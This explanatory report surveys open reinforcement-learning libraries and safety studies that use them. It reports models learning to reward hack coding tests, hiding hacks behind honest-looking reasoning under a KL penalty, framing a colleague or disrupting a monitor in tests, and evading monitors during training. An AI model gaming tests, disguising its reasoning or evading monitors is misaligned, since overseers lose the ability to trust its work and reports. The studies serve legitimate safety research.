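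Add-ons fill some of the gap. The Post-Training Toolkit, which appears in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, checks for known training problems. Its sample warning is about a DPO loss stuck at 0.693, the value for random guessing. One suggested fix is to reduce $\beta$, which would also weaken the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model.

*Trainsafe*, by AmmarHassona, describes an add-on that does examine behavior. He had trained an Arabic model with DPO, and the loss "looked perfect the entire run", but the finished model spoke Chinese. His tool checks the model's output at each evaluation for a change of language, repetition, copied prompts and broken formatting. It would probably have detected DeepSeek-R1-Zero switching between English and Chinese. It has no listed check for harmful answers or lost refusals, but users can attach it with only two lines of code.

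TRL add-ons of this kind can also stop a run by setting a flag in the trainer. This is the closest feature in these libraries to the stop cord OpenAI's researchers wanted, although a program triggers it instead of a labeler. More of the automation is designed to keep runs going. According to Hugging Face's survey of asynchronous libraries, open-instruct can recover when a generation program crashes in the middle of a rollout. This is useful on a long run, but it doesn't check whether training should continue.

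### Tests during training

TRL evaluates the model during training only if the user asks for it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an add-on for Weave, a logging service, that saves the model's responses at each evaluation, along with scores if the user supplies scoring functions. Users could run a safety test this way, but they would have to provide both the prompts and the scorer.

verl tests more often. With its sample configuration, it evaluates the model before training and then after every second step. The test set is GSM8K, the school math problems, so the results show whether the model is getting better at math.

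verl's default sampling in these tests would also hide rare failures. It generates one response per prompt and always picks the most likely next token. If a policy gives a harmful answer to some prompt 5% of the time, its most likely answer is probably harmless, and the test will miss the problem however often it runs. With 64 random samples, at least one would be harmful 96% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{64}$). Users can sample this way in verl, but they have to change the settings, and generating the extra responses takes more compute.

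OpenRLHF can save the version of the model that scores best on a chosen test. If the user doesn't choose one, the library uses the first metric it finds for how often the model answers correctly on its first try. This default is useful for math but doesn't measure safety. If one version solved 80% of problems and another solved 81% but had stopped refusing many harmful requests, the library would keep the second. Users can choose a safety score instead, but then math scores wouldn't affect which version is saved.

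### Recipes that name their version

verl's developers moved their recipes into a separate repository in January 2026. Each recipe comes with a small file giving the version of verl it needs, down to a particular change in the code for those that require it. The DAPO recipe, with its training data, is one of those outsiders can rerun. This fixes the problem that made OpenAI's 2019 release so hard to use, at least for the training library itself.

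Version numbers matter because defaults can change. In mid-2026, TRL's GRPO trainer defaulted to DAPO's way of averaging over tokens and no KL penalty, which is quite different from the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath*. If a paper's only description is "we used TRL's GRPO trainer", readers may not be able to tell whether there was a reference model.

### Method or neglect?

Libraries dropped some parts because the new methods didn't need them. In math runs, a program that checks answers replaces the reward model and is more accurate. DPO doesn't generate samples during training, so its developers had none to print.

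Neglect better explains the loss of parts that the new method could still use. GRPO brought back rollouts, but libraries did not go back to printing them by default. TRL's PPO trainer still has a KL penalty, which an adaptive controller could adjust as well as it did in 2019. A limit on harm would even take less compute now, because GRPO would need only the cost model, while Safe RLHF also needs a second value model to predict cost.

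AI judges now make many of the comparisons that people used to make, but DPO and reward models still depend on someone's choices between responses, so good labeling software is still needed.

The KL penalty belongs in both groups. The best argument for dropping it depends on an accurate verifier, but TRL's default $\beta$, the penalty's coefficient, is 0 for every kind of reward. A user who changes one line of the introductory script to replace the math checker with a reward model will train against a learned score with no penalty for drifting from the reference model.

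## What have safety researchers found when training with the current code?

OpenAI's 2019 team used the KL penalty partly because a policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes. Researchers have since measured how that happens. They have also used TRL and verl to train open models on tasks with deliberate loopholes, to see when the models start to cheat and what stops them.

### Measuring over-optimization

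OpenAI's 2020 summaries got worse when a policy was trained too hard against its reward model, but human labels cost too much to map the effect in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model could score any response cheaply, they could compare the score a policy was trained to raise with the gold score it was supposed to improve.

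The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With made-up values of 1 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20 nats. By 148 nats it is back to zero, and the policy is no better than when it started. The score the policy trains on can keep rising throughout.

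More comparisons and larger reward models gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty made a run settle earlier, much as stopping it early would, and Gao and colleagues left it off in their other experiments. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the settings. Even if it holds generally, the penalty is useful to developers who have no gold model to help them decide when to stop training.

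Rafailov and colleagues later found that the same curve fits DPO, with about half the error of a simple quadratic. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed theoretically that the penalty works if a reward model's very large errors are rare enough. If these errors are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model.

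Developers still have no rule for how far a policy can safely move, given the preference data they have. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for its effect, and that later work has often taken the reward model as given.

### Today's reward models can still be fooled

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 response pairs. Each pair has a good answer and a flawed one of similar length and style. For most pairs, two New York lawyers wrote or revised questions and answers about law and compliance, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one flaw. The rest came from an existing benchmark.

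The reward models preferred the good answer between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model had at least one weak category. When the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model chose the good answer only 21% of the time. Larger models didn't always do better. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9%, while another with 3 billion averaged 82.8%.

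These are fixed pairs, so the results don't show that a policy would find the same weaknesses during training. The results may also understate the problem, because a policy can generate millions of responses and find mistakes that no benchmark includes.

HARVE repairs a reward model with little compute. A reward model's last layer multiplies the model's internal vector for a response, $h$, by a fixed vector $w$ to get the score. The researchers find the directions in which flawed answers that the model scored too highly differ from good ones, and remove those directions from $w$. If $w$ is (2, 1) and the flawed answers differ only in the second coordinate, the edited vector is (2, 0), and the flaw no longer raises the score. On the categories it targeted, the edit raised accuracy by 21.1 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the better of two fine-tuning methods. Accuracy on the other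 categories mostly did not drop, though the largest model lost about 2 points. Only the last layer's numbers change, so an edited model should load in TRL or verl as before.

Rubrics have a similar problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies trained against weak graders made large gains that stronger graders did not confirm. Better graders reduced the problem but could not make up for a rubric that left out important kinds of failure.

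### Reproducing Anthropic's study with open code

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in its real coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Outsiders could not tell whether the result depended on Anthropic's AI model, Claude, or on its private training code. In March 2026 Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published an open reproduction in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

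The team started from TRL's GRPO trainer and changed the objective to DAPO. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, ran the model's code in isolation and scored it. The team trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were hard programming problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. Three loopholes let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. Passing the tests was worth 4 points and using the right format was worth 1.

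The team had to add a good deal to TRL. For speed, it ran generation and training at the same time, skipped groups of responses that gave no training signal, and passed updated weights through a shared disk. For safety, it logged how often the policy hacked and searched the reasoning for words about hacking. A reader pointed out that this search would also count reasoning that mentioned a loophole only to reject it. For the most important runs, the team used a language model to judge the reasoning instead.

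As in Anthropic's study, the models learned about the loopholes in one of two ways. In some runs, the team described the loopholes in the prompt and instructed the model not to use them. In others, the team first trained the model on about 70,000 artificial documents about reward hacks, such as blog posts and news articles.

### A penalty that hides the reasoning

In the runs with prompts, the team tried KL coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to hack at most settings. Even 0.02, 20 times the value DeepSeek used for R1, did not reliably prevent it. The one clear exception was the smaller Olmo model, which did not learn to hack when the penalty was off. In a wider set of runs, the larger Olmo model learned to hack faster at lower coefficients.

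The penalty also had an unexpected effect, which the researchers noticed while reading rollouts by hand. Without the penalty, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model usually wrote about the loophole in its reasoning before using it. With a coefficient of 0.02, the model more often reasoned as if it were honestly solving the problem, but then submitted a hack.

GRPO's formula suggests why. The tests check only the final program, so if the model can write the hack without thinking it through, mentioning the hack in its reasoning earns no extra reward. The penalty has more effect on tokens that earn no extra reward, so it pulls the reasoning back toward the reference model's, which is about solving problems. The model keeps using the hack because it earns a large reward.

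In June 2026 UK AISI published a follow-up that repeated the comparison with three random seeds for the larger Olmo model, and the pattern held each time. In a single pair of runs with Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was misleading without the penalty, and nearly all of it was misleading with the penalty. The penalty made up only 2–3% of the total loss.

Applying the penalty only to the final program, and not to the reasoning, cut misleading reasoning by about half. Deducting half a point when a judge found that the reasoning didn't match the program removed almost all of it. The team is wary of the second fix because a model trained to satisfy the judge might learn to exploit it.

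Models that wrote openly about their hacks in their reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of those that did not. The team tentatively suggests that a model learns a more general lesson when it reasons its way to a hack than when it memorizes one. If so, developers have to choose between making a model's cheating easy to see and limiting how much it leads to other misaligned behavior.

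### How misaligned were the models?

AISI gives these rates for some of its most misaligned runs, as percentages of responses:

| How the model learned of the loopholes | Model | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Published average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt, no KL penalty | Olmo 7B | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Prompt, no KL penalty | Olmo 32B | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
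| Prompt, no KL penalty | GPT-OSS 20B | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Documents, first seed | Olmo 7B | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Documents, second seed | Olmo 7B | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Documents, first seed | Olmo 32B | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Documents, second seed | Olmo 32B | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

The published averages look too low. The team dropped two of Anthropic's six tests because they didn't suit open models well, but the averages match the sum of the four remaining scores divided by six. Dividing by four gives 19.3% for the most misaligned run in the table, instead of 12.8%. The difference doesn't affect comparisons between runs, but it matters when comparing the rates with another study's.

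Most of the misalignment comes from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague, whereas a general change of character should show up more evenly across tests. For comparison, the team also trained the same models with the loopholes closed. The smaller Olmo model still became slightly more misaligned, so its increase is less certain than its high scores suggest. The larger Olmo model's increase over its comparison run was statistically significant in the runs with documents.

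The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from the documents. When the team accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, all four models learned to hack, but the largest became less misaligned.

The results also call for caution because the team used only two seeds per model in the runs with documents and, for most results, picked a checkpoint by hand just after hacking had peaked. The team also replaced Anthropic's graders, which had marked confused or evasive answers as misaligned, with one that was stricter about what counts as misaligned. The new grader is probably better, but the change makes it hard to tell whether the open models are less misaligned than Claude was or whether the grader just labels fewer answers as misaligned.

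Golechha and colleagues suspected that a wider variety of loopholes might produce more misalignment, because a model can memorize three tricks without learning to cheat in general. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, published by Yudelson and Ivanov in June 2026, counts against this. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a diverse set of hackable coding environments. Both models learned to hack and also did so in environments of a different kind, but neither became egregiously misaligned.

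Together, the open experiments support the first half of Anthropic's finding much better than the second. Models readily learn to exploit loopholes, but how much the rest of their behavior changes seems to depend on the model, how it learned about the loopholes and which test the researchers use.

### Small environments for testing remedies

The AISI team told its models about the loopholes, but Aria Wong, working with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, wanted an environment where a small model would find one by itself. In December 2025 they released a coding environment for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The environment has a flaw in how it tests programs. The model tried to exploit this flaw in fewer than one in a thousand responses before training, and successfully exploited it in about 79% afterward.

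The code extends verl, using vLLM to generate responses. The first version compared three remedies, with three seeds each:

- A penalty lowers the reward when a monitor flags a response as a hack.
- Screening leaves flagged responses out of the update.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable, then removes that instruction afterwards. The hope is that the model will connect hacking with the instruction and stop when it is gone.

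With a perfect monitor, the penalty held the rate of hacking near zero and screening held it to about 1%, and neither reduced coding ability. Inoculation prompting gave modest and very uneven protection.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, added a second environment, in which a medical chatbot earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) then added a third, in which the model writes short biographies. The reward gives too much weight to detail, so the model learns to invent facts. This later paper used ten seeds for each setting, and all of its runs had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which did not stop the hacking.

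The team mainly tested two kinds of monitor. One is a language model that reads the response, and the other is a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. When the team penalized the policy each time a monitor fired, neither kind worked well on the coding task, and most runs still ended in hacking. The policy can learn to evade a monitor during training, so the monitor's accuracy beforehand is a poor guide to how well it will work.

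For comparison, the researchers made artificial monitors by flipping some of the correct labels at random. At 90% accuracy, hacking should not pay. A response that compiles earns 0.5 and one that passes the tests earns another 3, which the penalty cancels. A hack therefore earns

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, and gets a wrongful penalty 10% of the time, earns

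$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

At 70% accuracy, the same calculation favors hacking, by 1.40 to 0.65. Accuracy therefore matters. The kind of error also matters, because a policy cannot learn to exploit random errors.

Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. On the standard problems, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time, every unmonitored run ended in hacking. On an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time, 60% of unmonitored runs did. Honest solutions earn reward more often on easier problems, so the policy gains less by hacking.

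Wong and colleagues combined these lessons in the other two environments. They used easier problems, set the monitors to flag more responses, chose a stronger language model as the judge and screened with the probe. In the medical environment, this reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. For biographies, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 percentage points, but the probe cut it by only 9.

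The conference abstract for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* says hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. But the November 2026 version of the paper claims a return to pre-training levels for only some interventions, and adds that none fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance. The experiments cover only one small model, with its reasoning turned off, and only loopholes the researchers already knew about.

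### Advantage modification and djinn

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a similar coding task and found that the models tried to cheat almost immediately and failed, went back to honest attempts for a while, and then returned to cheating with more success. This happened with all five seeds for both main models. Limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update made the models return to cheating sooner, which fits Wong and colleagues' result with easier problems.

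Their remedy, advantage modification, needs no examples of hacking. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether someone was taking a shortcut, and used the model's activations on them to find a "shortcut" direction. During training, a response that scores above its group's average in that direction loses some of its reward:

$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big),$$

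where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above average and $\alpha$ is 2. A successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and a $z$ of 1 ends up with −1.6. A correct solution with a below-average score keeps its full 3.5.

| Model | Hack rate, no intervention | With a language-model judge | With advantage modification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 15.1% |
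| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | Not tested | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | Not tested | 16.0% |

The method helps a great deal, but a model that cheats 15–25% of the time is unreliable. The paper's description of the method is also puzzling, because Wu and Tang say they take the shortcut score from the last token of the prompt. All the responses in a GRPO group share a prompt, so they would all get the same score. The code presumably takes the score from the response instead, but anyone rebuilding the method from the paper would have to guess.

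Hacking was much harder to produce in djinn, a testbed from the open research group EleutherAI. It has about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of loophole. Each kind has its own flawed checker, and there is a secure checker for comparison. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for loopholes. The smaller Qwen3-4B reliably learned to hack in Wong's environment, but there the same trick worked on every problem.

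The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on the other 13. When not prompted to hack, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new loopholes and Qwen 3 32B less than 5%. A remedy that works on one model family may therefore look better or worse on another for unrelated reasons.

### Can other people rerun these experiments?

In a funding request on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, Wong says that other teams are using the Qwen3-4B code. One outside user reports that its results replicate and that it is cheap to run. But another person who ran the version without any remedy saw almost no hacking. Wong offered to help find the cause, but the public discussion does not give one. That person also could not find the datasets in the repository at first, a problem Wong then fixed.

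One researcher also got a different result from AISI's, reporting 100% hacking after 300 steps with the smaller Olmo model and no KL penalty, the setting in which AISI saw no hacking. Golechha and colleagues were not surprised, and replied that different environments or settings could explain the difference. Another reader deleted the reasoning of one of AISI's released models and let the model continue. It still hacked in 20 out of 20 attempts, which supports the idea that the written reasoning no longer affected whether it hacked.

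Wong's repository includes a fixed copy of verl and adds most of its own code around it, so later changes to verl can't break it. But the copy will become outdated, as OpenAI's TensorFlow code did, and may not support newer models or hardware. AISI released its environments, data, settings and trained models, but not its training code, which relies on internal systems. It provides instructions for repeating the work with ordinary TRL. These should be easier to adapt to new versions, but a user who follows them won't be running the code that produced the results.

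EleutherAI could not easily set up one reinforcement learning package that supported both Qwen and Google's Gemma models, so its choice of software partly determined which models it studied.

Shared libraries also spread mistakes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports incorrect gradients for the KL penalty in widely used public libraries, citing TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. The value of the usual GRPO penalty, for example, is an unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$, the divergence that OpenAI penalized in 2019. But training uses the gradient, and differentiating the estimate token by token gives, on average, the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence in the opposite direction. AISI built on TRL's GRPO trainer, so its finding about hidden reasoning may not apply to a penalty that works as OpenAI's did.

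### Would preserved safety code have been more useful?

Safety researchers seem to have needed general-purpose libraries that could train models with little compute more than they needed OpenAI's old code. Wong's first round of experiments cost $7,909, mostly for rented GPUs. Each run in the later paper took 8 to 12 GPU-hours, so ten seeds took roughly 100. OpenAI's largest PPO run in 2020 took about 7,700 GPU-hours, on older hardware. If each run had needed far more compute, the researchers would have had to rely on one or two seeds, and Wong's December experiments had already shown that a single run could give the wrong answer.

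The old code would also have been a poor starting point for this research because it couldn't run a model's programs in isolation and supported only GPT-2, which could hardly have solved these coding problems or found the loopholes. Researchers keep building small testbeds because the current libraries accept any reward function. For example, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a minimal one built around a math puzzle.

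Keeping the KL penalty on by default would not have solved much either. The penalty did not prevent hacking in AISI's experiments or Wong's, and in AISI's it made the hacking harder to see. It helped that TRL still offered the penalty as an option, because the team could compare runs with and without it.

Researchers don't entirely have to choose between general libraries and safety code. AISI wrote its own measure of hacking and Wong's team built its own monitors because neither library included them. A maintained tool for people to read rollouts would have suited all these projects, and AISI's most surprising result came from someone reading samples.

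The libraries have been useful to people who set out to study safety and know what to add to them. A developer who installs TRL to train a coding assistant gets the same low costs, but doesn't get a count of the tests the model hacked or a second checker to compare with the first.
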